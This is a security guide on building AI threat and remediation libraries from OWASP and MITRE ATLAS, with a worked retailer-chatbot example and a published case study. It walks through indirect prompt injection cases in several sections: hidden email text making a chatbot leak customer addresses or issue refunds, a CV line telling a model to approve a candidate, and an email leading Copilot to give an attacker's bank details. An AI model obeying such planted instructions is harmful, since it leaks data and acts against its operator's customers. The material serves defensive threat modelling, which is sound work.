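# Building an organisation's own AI threat library and remediation library from open-source frameworks

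## What a threat library and a remediation library contain

A threat library is an organisation's record of what can go wrong in the AI applications it runs. Each entry ties one threat to named components, data and consequences. A remediation library is the matching set of playbooks. Each playbook gives the steps that reduce a threat or group of threats, the person responsible for those steps, the tests that check them, and the plan for responding if they fail. Security teams usually start both libraries from a source catalogue and adapt it to their own software. A source catalogue is a public, generic list, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (ten kinds of risk in software that uses large language models) or MITRE ATLAS (techniques that attackers use against AI systems).

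### Threat, vulnerability, control and risk

Suppose a retailer's chatbot reads customers' support emails, looks up their orders and replies. One threat is that a stranger gets the chatbot to send him a customer's home address. The vulnerability is the weakness that makes this possible, which here is that the chatbot's account on the order system can open every customer's record. A control is a measure against the threat, such as a rule that the account may open only the records of the customer whose email it is answering. This rule helps only if the retailer also checks that the email really comes from that customer. Risk combines how likely the leak is with how much harm it would do. The risk that remains with the rule in place is the residual risk, and a named person has to accept it.

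Official definitions are less consistent. The public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty definitions of *threat*. Most describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems, but one reads "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which most other people would call only one of the two parts of risk. The glossary usually defines *risk* as a function of an event's impact and its likelihood. TaoSecurity's *Risk, Threat, and Vulnerability 101* (2005) quotes an older NIST definition of vulnerability that covers flaws in procedures as well as in design and code, whether somebody exploits them or triggers them by accident. The nearest NIST term to a control is a countermeasure. HITRUST's *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* reprints a NIST definition of it as any action, device, procedure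 or technique that makes a system less vulnerable.

Risk managers have traditionally ranked risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues that this method fails for very large systems. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, and multiplying by a tiny probability makes a severe failure look tolerable. Microsoft would set priorities by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

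At the retailer's 2,000 emails a day, by contrast, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once every 500 days. That estimate holds only for accidents, because an attacker can deliberately create conditions that would almost never arise by chance, as Hernan, Lambert and colleagues pointed out in *Threat Modeling* (2006).

### The four questions

Both libraries grow out of threat modelling, a software engineering practice that predates chatbots. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". In practice, a team works through four questions. Adam Shostack, who spent years on threat modelling at Microsoft, traces their wording to work between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*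 (2024), he asks people not to rephrase them.

Teams usually answer the question "What are we working on?" with a drawing. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The retailer's team would draw the chatbot and what it interacts with, and leave out the rest of the shop.

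The next question is "What can go wrong?", and the threat library stores the answers. The question is deliberately worded in plain language so that executives and engineers can answer it together without arguing about what counts as a threat.

The remediation library stores the answers to "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Elimination is easy to forget. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents nobody looks at again. The sensible response is to stop collecting them. The retailer could likewise decide that its chatbot doesn't need access to home addresses.

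The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Manifesto's wording is "a good enough job", which Shostack finds useful for beginners but less useful over the years, because it is hard to say what good enough is. An organisation can answer part of this question with the tests in a playbook. It can answer the rest later, by checking whether penetration tests and incident reports reveal fewer or less serious problems.

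A source catalogue helps answer only one of the four questions. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine matches public frameworks to the questions. It places both the OWASP list and ATLAS under the second, "What can go wrong?", and warns that a taxonomy alone is insufficient. A team that copies a catalogue into a spreadsheet takes its answer to the second question from someone else and skips the first.

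### The data flow diagram and STRIDE

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic form with four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them. Security engineers add trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of a system that they trust to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that the system may need to validate or block data that crosses such a boundary.

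The retailer's diagram is small. The customer is an external entity, and so is the order system, which another team runs. The mail server and the chatbot are processes. The inbox is a data store. Six flows connect them:

- the customer's email to the mail server
- the mail server's copy to the inbox
- the email from the inbox to the chatbot
- the chatbot's query to the order system
- the order record back to the chatbot
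- the reply to the customer

Hernan and colleagues suggest checking that every data store in such a diagram has a writer and a reader. If data goes in and never comes out, the diagram is missing a reader.

Once the team has a diagram, it needs a way to find threats. Shostack recalls that Microsoft used to ask developers to brainstorm, and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure. That structure was STRIDE, a list of six threat categories that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. Each category is the loss of one security property.

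| Category | Property lost | What it could mean for the retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes under a customer's address and gets that customer's order details |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes an email while it sits in the inbox |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a cancellation, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's address |
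| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of very long emails stalls the queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A sender with no right to issue refunds gets the chatbot to issue one |

Newcomers find repudiation less intuitive than the other threat categories. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* explains it as a user denying an action when the other parties cannot prove otherwise, so the control is usually some kind of record.

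Not every STRIDE category applies to every element. In Hernan and colleagues' chart, processes face all six threats, flows and stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities face spoofing and repudiation. The retailer's eleven elements therefore give 37 combinations to consider. Scandariato and colleagues, as cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found that STRIDE takes a relatively long time and tends to leave threats undiscovered. Microsoft recommends STRIDE mainly for people new to threat modelling and warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker.

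Practitioners also disagree about how far to trust flows inside a trust boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare application, drew eight boundaries, treated every flow across one as a possible attack path and assumed that flows inside a boundary were secure. Hernan and colleagues gave inside flows less attention but still examined them, because the modeller may have put the boundary in the wrong place. Their approach looks right for systems that pass free text around, because a stranger's email is still untrusted after the retailer's mail server has filed it in the inbox, inside the boundary.

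### Why language models strain the method

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. If a web form passes a customer's name to a database, the developer can use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately so that the database never runs the name as a command. This is the standard defence against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in form fields.

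Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The retailer's developer writes some instructions ("answer politely, look up the order number"), the software pastes the customer's email underneath, and the model receives all of it as one text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Developers can mark the email as data, or use a model trained to prioritise the developer's instructions. Both methods make a successful injection less likely, but neither gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a method that does.

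Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input himself. In indirect prompt injection, as Cisco describes it, the input arrives through a third-party channel. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate who never uses the system himself can hide a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview.

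How much an injection can do depends on what the model is connected to. Many applications use retrieval, in which the software fetches documents relevant to the query and adds them to the prompt. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can therefore add text to the prompt. Many applications also give the model tools, which are functions it can call, such as searching the order system or issuing a refund. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act in several steps, and Microsoft warns that a single prompt to an agent can trigger several actions. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, goes further and tells designers to treat the model itself as a potential threat actor and deny it anything they would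 deny an attacker.

STRIDE covers this only partly. The man who emails hidden instructions to the retailer may be using his own name and address, so he isn't spoofing, and he doesn't tamper with stored data. The result could be information disclosure or elevation of privilege, depending on what the chatbot can reach. An analyst who works through the diagram one cell at a time can therefore write down several consequences and miss their common cause. Some failures also involve no attacker. If the chatbot promises a refund that the retailer's policy rules out, and a member of staff believes it, none of the six categories quite fits.

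The other difficulty is that outputs vary, so the same email can get a harmless reply on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. Microsoft advises reasoning about ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, whereas older threat modelling could follow a single path through the code. One clean run of a playbook test proves very little, so the team has to repeat the attempt many times and record how often it succeeds.

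The older method, STRIDE, can still be useful. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that engineers had already extended it to connected devices, cars and industrial control systems, each time by adding threat categories or diagram elements. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* has teams document the model's tool permissions alongside its data flows and trust boundaries.

### Why a generic catalogue is not enough

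Without a catalogue, a team finds only the threats that its members know about and, as Hernan and colleagues add, remember on the day. But the volunteers who write a public list have never seen the retailer's order system, so they cannot say which records the chatbot's account can open, which company supplies the model, or who will respond to a leak. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* itself describes "What can go wrong?" as research into the threats that apply to your application.

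The basic arrangement of a library matters because threats and remediations depend on how an organisation uses AI. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* separates organisations that train a model, those that operate one somebody else trained, and those that call one over the internet. A firm that runs a model for its customers has to put safety tools in place itself, while a firm that calls a supplier's model has to worry about what each call discloses to the supplier. Shostack criticises guidance that blurs such cases or gives readers tasks they cannot carry out, such as estimating the probability of an attack when they know no more about it than the guidance's writers did.

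Compare two lines about the same threat. A generic catalogue might have this:

> Prompt injection: crafted input overrides the model's instructions and causes unintended behaviour.

The retailer's own library could have this:

> Anyone who can email the support address can include hidden text that makes the reply chatbot fetch another customer's order and send back that customer's name and home address. The chatbot's account on the order system can read all customer records. The owner is the head of customer-service systems.

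In its guidance on secure design, Microsoft recommends that a threat description name the threat actor, the preconditions, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users. The retailer's line includes all of these, names an owner, and, unlike the generic line, points to a remedy. David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing something from an outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party. For the retailer, this means giving the model an account that can open only the sender's own orders, a change the head of customer-service systems can request today.

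The same generic line would become a different entry for a different application. If the retailer also has a tool that summarises staff meeting notes but cannot look anything up or send anything, an injected instruction can spoil a summary and do little else. The owner might reasonably accept that risk and sign the entry.

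## Two source catalogues compared: the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

The OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS describe many of the same attacks for different purposes. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers rank the ten risks on its list by seriousness. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both MITRE catalogues group attackers' methods, called techniques, under attackers' goals, called tactics. The OWASP list is more useful for deciding what to fix first, and ATLAS for working out how an attack would unfold.

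### Indirect prompt injection in both catalogues

For the retailer's entry about hidden instructions in customers' emails, the nearest match in the OWASP list is LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection. Each entry in the list documents a risk, its attack scenarios and its mitigations, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. LLM01 covers every kind of prompt injection, so the team has to pick out the parts about content that the model reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. The designer should therefore limit what the model may do and where its output can go.

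ATLAS has a separate record for indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* reproduces its definition, which is close to Cisco's and includes the possibility that the attacker hides the prompt from the user. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record from May 2026, shows the other fields.

| Field | OWASP LLM01:2026 | ATLAS AML.T0051.001 | What the retailer adds |
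|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Every kind of prompt injection | Injection through a data channel the model reads | The support inbox, which anyone can email |
| Identifier | A rank and a year | A stable technique number | Its own entry number |
| Attacker's goal | No separate field | Execution, the tactic of the parent technique | Customers' addresses, or a refund |
| Examples | Attack scenarios | 13 case studies | Its own incidents and test results |
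| Strength of evidence | A place in the ranking | "Demonstrated" | Likelihood and impact for this chatbot |
| Mitigations | General design advice | Two, one of them logging | Chosen controls, an owner and a date |
| Data format | A document to download | Files that software can read | Links to its diagram, tickets and tests |

ATLAS techniques keep their numbers, but an OWASP number is a position in a ranking and can refer to a different risk in each edition. LLM03 meant supply chain risks in the 2025 edition and means excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job needs) in the 2026 edition, so a library that cites "LLM03" without the year is ambiguous.

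The case studies are the best part of the ATLAS record. In one from August 2024, researchers at the security firm Zenity sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches its user's mail. When the user later asked for a supplier's bank details, the assistant gave the attacker's details instead. The retailer faces the same route of attack, an outsider's email that a model reads later, so the team could cite the case to an executive who doubts that the threat is real.

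All 13 case studies are labelled "exercise", which means that researchers carried out the attacks to show that they worked. This fits the record's maturity rating. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the lowest rating, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next rating, "demonstrated", is for exercises on realistic systems, and "realized" is for techniques that real attackers have used. PromptRiskDB lists the parent technique, AML.T0051, as realized. The retailer should copy the rating of the record it uses, because the parent's rating would overstate the evidence for indirect prompt injection.

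The organisation should also read the case studies before citing them. One of the 13 case studies is about ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own machines. A researcher found its control panels exposed on the internet and typed prompts straight into the chat, which most people would call direct injection.

This technique has few listed mitigations. PromptRiskDB gives a count of two but displays only one, AI telemetry logging, which can help a team notice an unsafe prompt but doesn't block it. The technique's page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, has no defensive artifacts, only a request for contributions. The retailer would do better to take its first ideas for controls from OWASP and its evidence from ATLAS.

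### How MITRE builds and publishes ATLAS

The current ATLAS release is 2026.05, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. MITRE's data file for that release (2026), dated 27 May, contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies, and EC-Council, a training company, gives 35 mitigations. EC-Council doesn't name a release, but its other totals match those of 2026.05. In September 2025 ATLAS had 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, so the number of techniques has grown by about half and the number of mitigations by about a third.

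These numbers will date quickly because MITRE has moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. A team can keep up because MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as data. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) describes a single file that holds the tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies in YAML, a plain-text format that software can read. MITRE also supplies schemas for checking the file's structure and a version in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information.

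The retailer could write a short script that loads the file, finds AML.T0051.001 and stores its name, description and release number beside the library's own entry. Each month the script would compare the new file with the stored copy and open a ticket if the record had changed. Someone would still have to decide whether the change matters to the chatbot. With the OWASP list, someone would also have to compare the versions by hand.

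Anyone can submit a case study to MITRE ATLAS, and the ATLAS website checks each uploaded file against a schema. The September 2025 release included a new case study from a user. MITRE also worked with sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, on a project that Cunningham and Dotter credit with more than 20 new case studies. MITRE investigates some incidents itself. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw (formerly ClawdBot) to ATLAS techniques and looked for techniques that several attacks depended on.

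The ATLAS case studies cover incidents that companies and researchers chose to publish and those MITRE chose to look into. CyberDefenders calls them real attacks on real systems. The systems were real, but in the indirect prompt injection cases all the attackers were researchers. A team can learn how an attack works from the case studies, but can't use the number of them to estimate how often it happens.

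### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP tries to measure how often things go wrong. Earlier editions of its list depended on practitioners' votes. In the August 2026 edition, votes carried 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 incidents carried the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project's leaders kept the data's share small because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

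The votes and the incident data disagreed most about two entries. Misinformation (false or misleading output that someone or something acts on) ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident data, and it rose two places to seventh on the list. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten by incident count alone.

A weighted average of ranks could not easily have produced this list. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both would score 2 and take first place. Sensitive information disclosure may be such a risk, yet it finished second. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as the only entry on which the vote and data fully agree. OWASP probably used a finer measure than ranks, such as each risk's share of the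 votes, or settled the top place by judgement. Invicti, which sells security testing tools, says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect".

### Why prompt injection leaves few public records

OWASP explains the low count as a defence effect. Security teams put so much effort into blocking prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. Invicti goes further and says low incident counts mean the defences are working.

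That may be partly right, but the data would look the same if the defences did very little. One reason is that public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers use. The retailer built its chatbot for its own use. If a stranger tricked it into revealing a customer's address, there would be no product to list, and the retailer would have little reason to tell anyone except the customer and the regulator.

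Someone who did record the leak might also classify it by its result. A leaked address looks like sensitive information disclosure, and a refund the chatbot should never have issued looks like excessive agency. Those risks are second and third on OWASP's list, and the incident data supported both placements. Some of the missing prompt injections could be counted under those two risks. Others could be among the reports OWASP set aside for having too little detail to classify, since showing that a hidden instruction caused a leak takes more detail than showing that a leak occurred. Invicti gives the original total as 7,714, so OWASP set aside 1,075 reports, about 14%.

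Many victims may never know they were attacked, because an email carrying hidden instructions looks like any other in the inbox. CyberDefenders finds that most teams don't audit the prompts a model receives or the tools it calls.

It is also possible that attackers seldom try such attacks, because stealing a password still works. The 13 exercises in ATLAS are equally consistent with this and with undetected attacks.

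If effort alone produced the defence effect, sensitive information disclosure should also have a low count, because companies have spent decades and a great deal of money on preventing data leaks. Yet it still ranks high in the incident data. OWASP could reply that defences against prompt injection work better, but that would be hard to reconcile with the advice at the front of its own list, which is to assume that the model will be fooled.

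Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many attacks were attempted, how many systems were exposed, and how well each system was defended. If OWASP is right, poorly defended systems should suffer many more successful injections than well-defended ones, and the well-defended systems' logs should show many blocked attempts. Public databases don't show how successful injections vary with defences or how many attempts were blocked. Until someone collects this data, misfiled and unnoticed attacks seem at least as good an explanation as successful defence.

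A team that copies OWASP's ranking into its library also takes on this uncertainty. If other companies' defences explain the low count, a retailer that has spent nothing on defence can't rely on it. If attacks go unnoticed, the retailer's own lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety until it starts logging. In both cases, it should set its priorities by who can reach the chatbot and what the chatbot can do. Prompt injection would probably come first, because anyone can email the support address. Misinformation might well come second rather than seventh, because a chatbot can wrongly promise a refund without being attacked.

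### Five other catalogues

The same foundation publishes a separate list for agents, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which first appeared in December 2025. According to a distinction quoted by Help Net Security, the LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when the model has tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The retailer's chatbot looks up orders, so its team should read both. OWASP also hosts the AI Exchange, a large online guide that covers threats to AI systems and controls against them.

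NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, is closer to a reference book. It classifies attacks by the type of model, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps this arrangement in its November draft. MAESTRO, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the market of agents around it, and is used to identify what could go wrong within and between layers. PLOT4ai began as a library of privacy threats and now also covers matters such as bias and safety.

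The table's licence column uses CC for Creative Commons, a family of standard copyright licences.

| Catalogue | Unit of description | Audience | Format | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | A ranked risk in applications where the model acts | Teams that build or secure agents | Document to download | CC BY-SA 4.0 (share-alike) |
| OWASP AI Exchange | A threat with its controls | Security and AI engineers, and writers of standards | Website | CC0 (no conditions) |
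| NIST taxonomy | A class of attack | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | Report with an index and a glossary | US government work, generally free of copyright in the US |
| CSA's MAESTRO | A threat at one layer of an agent system, or across layers | Security engineers, researchers and developers | Article that sets out a method | CSA's own terms |
| PLOT4ai | A question about one threat | Project teams, including people outside security | Cards and a website | CC BY-SA 4.0 (share-alike) |

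The unit of description matters most to someone building a library. An entry can start from a NIST class or an OWASP risk. A MAESTRO layer is a place to look for threats, so it belongs with the data flow diagram. PLOT4ai's questions are useful in a meeting, particularly for failures that involve no attacker, which the security catalogues tend to neglect.

### What the licences allow

A share-alike licence such as CC BY-SA 4.0 lets anyone copy and change a text, even for profit. They must credit the source, say what they changed, and offer any adapted version they share under the same licence or a compatible one. The 2025 edition of the OWASP LLM list carried this licence, and a team using the 2026 edition should check its licence page.

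Both conditions apply when someone shares the material with the public. Suppose the retailer pastes OWASP's mitigations for prompt injection into its internal wiki and rewrites them for the chatbot. Its own staff are not the public, so it can keep the result private. If it later publishes the library, it must credit OWASP and let anyone, including competitors, copy and adapt the rewritten text. It is less clear whether giving the library to contractors or customers counts as sharing it with the public, so the retailer should ask a lawyer first.

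Permissive licences have fewer conditions. Apache 2.0, which is common for software and data, requires people who pass the material on to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. They can license their own additions under other terms. CC0 has no conditions, so the retailer could copy text from the AI Exchange into a product and sell it.

A public index of software projects lists the licence for the ATLAS data only as "other", so the retailer should read the licence file that comes with the data before republishing anything.

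Copyright protects wording, not ideas, so anyone may write that an email can carry hidden instructions. If the retailer writes an entry in its own words about its own inbox and order system, it probably has no legal obligation to OWASP, though crediting the source is courteous. If copied and original sentences are mixed in one paragraph, staff are unlikely to remember a year later which are which. The simplest precaution is to give each entry a separate field for text copied from a source catalogue, with the source, edition and licence beside it. The retailer can then delete that field before publishing and keep the rest.

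### Where crosswalks lose information

A crosswalk is a table that matches entries in one catalogue to entries in another. It saves work when an auditor and the security team use different catalogues. The 2026 edition of the OWASP list includes one as an appendix, which maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks and gives the version of each. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also offers a larger crosswalk in its *Resources Library*, covering 51 vulnerabilities from four lists.

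The difficulty is that entries seldom match one to one. At least four ATLAS records fall wholly or partly under LLM01:

- AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection
- AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection
- AML.T0051.002, triggered prompt injection, which MITRE D3FEND's *Triggered* defines as injection that a user's action or an event sets off
- AML.T0093, in which, according to PromptRiskDB's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, an attacker plants a prompt through a public application for an AI system to read later

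Suppose the retailer hires testers who type attacks directly into the chatbot's test console and send none through the inbox. They report their work as AML.T0051.000, and the retailer, which keeps its records by OWASP number, marks LLM01 as tested. When an auditor asks for coverage by ATLAS technique, someone runs the crosswalk from OWASP to ATLAS, and LLM01 expands into all four records. The report then shows indirect prompt injection, the retailer's most serious threat, as tested, even though nobody has tried it.

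The conversion to LLM01 lost the distinction between kinds of injection, and converting back could not restore it. The conversion to LLM01 also lost the order of events. AML.T0093 covers the arrival of the malicious email, and AML.T0051.001 covers the model reading it. A filter on the mail server acts when the email arrives, and a limit on the chatbot's account takes effect after the model has read it. Under LLM01 both become controls against prompt injection, so a manager might conclude that one of them is redundant.

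The retailer can avoid most of this by recording each test and control under the narrowest identifier that fits and converting to broader ones only for reports. It should also record in each row of its crosswalk whether the two entries are equal, one contains the other, or they merely overlap. If LLM01 is marked as containing AML.T0051.000, a reader can see that a test for AML.T0051.000 doesn't cover all of LLM01.

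### Gaps that the Coalition for Secure AI found

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Cisco, IBM and Amazon, reviewed the main frameworks from the defender's side in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025). It concluded that none of them gives security teams enough guidance on what to do. NIST's frameworks identify risks well but give few specifics about reducing them. ATLAS catalogues attacks but lacks defensive playbooks. The OWASP list is practical, but it covers only language models and doesn't fit well with how large companies manage risk. MIT's AI Risk Repository catalogues more than 1,000 risks but offers defenders little guidance on them.

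CoSAI found that teams using several frameworks together lose time reconciling overlapping terms, such as "Model Security" in NIST's work and "ML Attack Staging" in ATLAS. The frameworks also differ in how abstract they are. One might tell a company to establish AI governance and another to implement gradient masking, which hides from attackers how a model responds to small changes in its input. Nobody explains how to get from the first instruction to the second, and CoSAI said organisations needed "translation layers" that did not yet exist.

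CoSAI also says that frameworks built for ordinary software overlook that models mix instructions with data and that their outputs vary even when the version stays the same. It adds that some weaknesses appear only as people interact with a system, so nobody can find them by inspecting the system beforehand.

The review is a considered opinion by practitioners and contains no measurements. In places it is too generous to ATLAS. It describes the techniques as observed in production environments, but MITRE's own maturity ratings show that some have worked only in research settings. Its complaint about missing defences does match the ATLAS record for indirect prompt injection, which lists two mitigations. Its translation layer is also close to how a threat library links "prompt injection" to a named inbox, account and owner.

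Some gaps have narrowed since CoSAI approved the review in July 2025. OWASP now publishes its crosswalks. AIDEFEND, an open catalogue of defences, links countermeasures to known attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that imitates prompt injection attacks on a company's chatbot so defenders can practise against them. This code would suit the retailer well, but in May MITRE was still planning to release it.

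## Tailoring a catalogue to one application: an email-to-report system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a real system at a small or medium-sized firm, unlike the retailer's chatbot, which is an invented example. Customers email the firm with PDFs attached, and the system reads both and writes each customer a market report. The researchers drew it as a data flow diagram with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They count three of the processes as using a language model, but they analyse four: reading PDFs, reading emails, preparing customers' records and writing reports. The models run on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, so the firm neither trains nor hosts them.

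### What the researchers found with three methods

The researchers wanted to know how well existing threat modelling methods for AI would work on such a system. They screened 337 papers, kept eight, and applied three methods:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework combines STRIDE with older attacks on machine learning, such as working out from a model's answers what its training data contained.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
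- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. The user draws the system with AI-specific symbols, and the tool looks up matching threats in public catalogues, including ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

They then checked the results against the 2025 edition of the OWASP list.

| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
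| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (use heavy enough to stall the service or run up a large bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Of the nine categories that apply, the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three and the other two methods covered four. The framework missed prompt injection, which looks like a serious gap for a system that reads other people's documents, but this may partly reflect how the threats were labelled. The framework does include evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change what the model does, and the researchers assigned an OWASP category only when the match was clear.

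With all three methods, the researchers recorded poisoning at many points in the diagram, although the firm does not train any models. For this firm, most of those findings amount to customers sending false data.

The diagrams help explain the gaps. None of the methods has symbols for supply chain components such as third-party software libraries, and ThreatFinderAI looks up threats only for components in the diagram, so it finds none for these. Excessive agency and misinformation depend partly on what people do with a model's output, and a data flow diagram doesn't show whether anyone reads a report before it goes to the customer.

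The OWASP list is also an imperfect measure, because a method gets no credit for finding a threat outside the ten categories. The master's thesis *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) describes the list as a collection of top risks, not a comprehensive threat model. Karagjaur reviewed 45 sources and identified 24 attack variants.

### What the firm's developers thought

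Seven members of the firm's development team rated each method on seven criteria, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort it would take. ThreatFinderAI came first on all of them. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats that arise from how people use the system, which is consistent with the gaps in the table.

The developers found prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive data the most valuable threats to know about. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services on its own. The developers said that to adopt a method they would want templates or checklists, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to their existing ticketing system, none of which requires a better catalogue.

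The ratings are weaker evidence than the table because the developers read the researchers' report on the three methods and did not apply the methods themselves. Their scores for effort are therefore predictions. The study also covers only one system, so another firm's diagram could produce different gaps.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which seven people with no security background applied ThreatFinderAI to a healthcare platform. Four experts had already identified 44 threats to the platform, and they judged that four of the seven participants, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, and participants had to discard the irrelevant ones themselves. Their ratings of the tool averaged about 62 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

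### Train, host or call

The tailoring that follows is an illustration built on the study's diagram. The firm's account settings, owners and scores are invented.

Shostack's distinction between training, hosting and calling a model offers a quick way to shorten a catalogue. Training brings threats to the training data, while hosting brings threats to the stored model and the machines that run it. An organisation that only calls a model can concentrate on what it sends, what it gets back, what the surrounding software does with the answer, and how far it can trust the supplier. The same model can be hosted locally or called from a supplier. Karagjaur drew one diagram for a copy of Mistral Small on a local machine and another for Mistral's own hosted service.

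The email-to-report firm uses models run by a supplier, so it has no training environment or model servers of its own and can set aside attacks on them. But problems at the supplier can still affect the firm. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* advises turning any control that an organisation can't apply itself into a requirement for the supplier, and then checking the supplier's evidence.

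For a hosted model, the firm would ask where the model runs, how long the supplier keeps the data, what it logs and who can read the logs. The firm should ask for precise answers because, according to the Exchange, some suppliers that promise a "private instance" mean that only the customer's interface to the model is private, while the model itself runs on shared machines. The model must read its input unencrypted, so every customer record in a prompt leaves the firm in readable form.

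### Components and trust boundaries

The team next lists what each component reads, what its account can open and where its output goes. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, treats the origin of a prompt's content and the model's access to other resources as design choices that affect a system's security. The study's diagram shows where the content comes from, but the team has to look up the model's access in the account settings.

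Suppose that the PDF process saves the text it extracts with the sender's records. The report process later reads those records, and its account can open the records of every customer. Nobody checks a report before the system sends it. Data then crosses three important trust boundaries:

- from a customer into the firm, in an email or a PDF
- from the firm to Azure OpenAI, in each prompt
- from the firm back to a customer, in a report or on a dashboard

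Text from a stranger's PDF reaches the report process through the customer records, even though that process never handles an email. The text is still untrusted, like the email in the retailer's inbox. The team should therefore mark every store and flow that can carry it.

### Dropping threats and adding others

The team can now go through the source catalogue and remove the threats that cannot apply to this system. For each one, it should record why the threat was removed and what change to the system would make it apply again.

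| Dropped threat | Reason | When to reconsider it |
|---|---|---|
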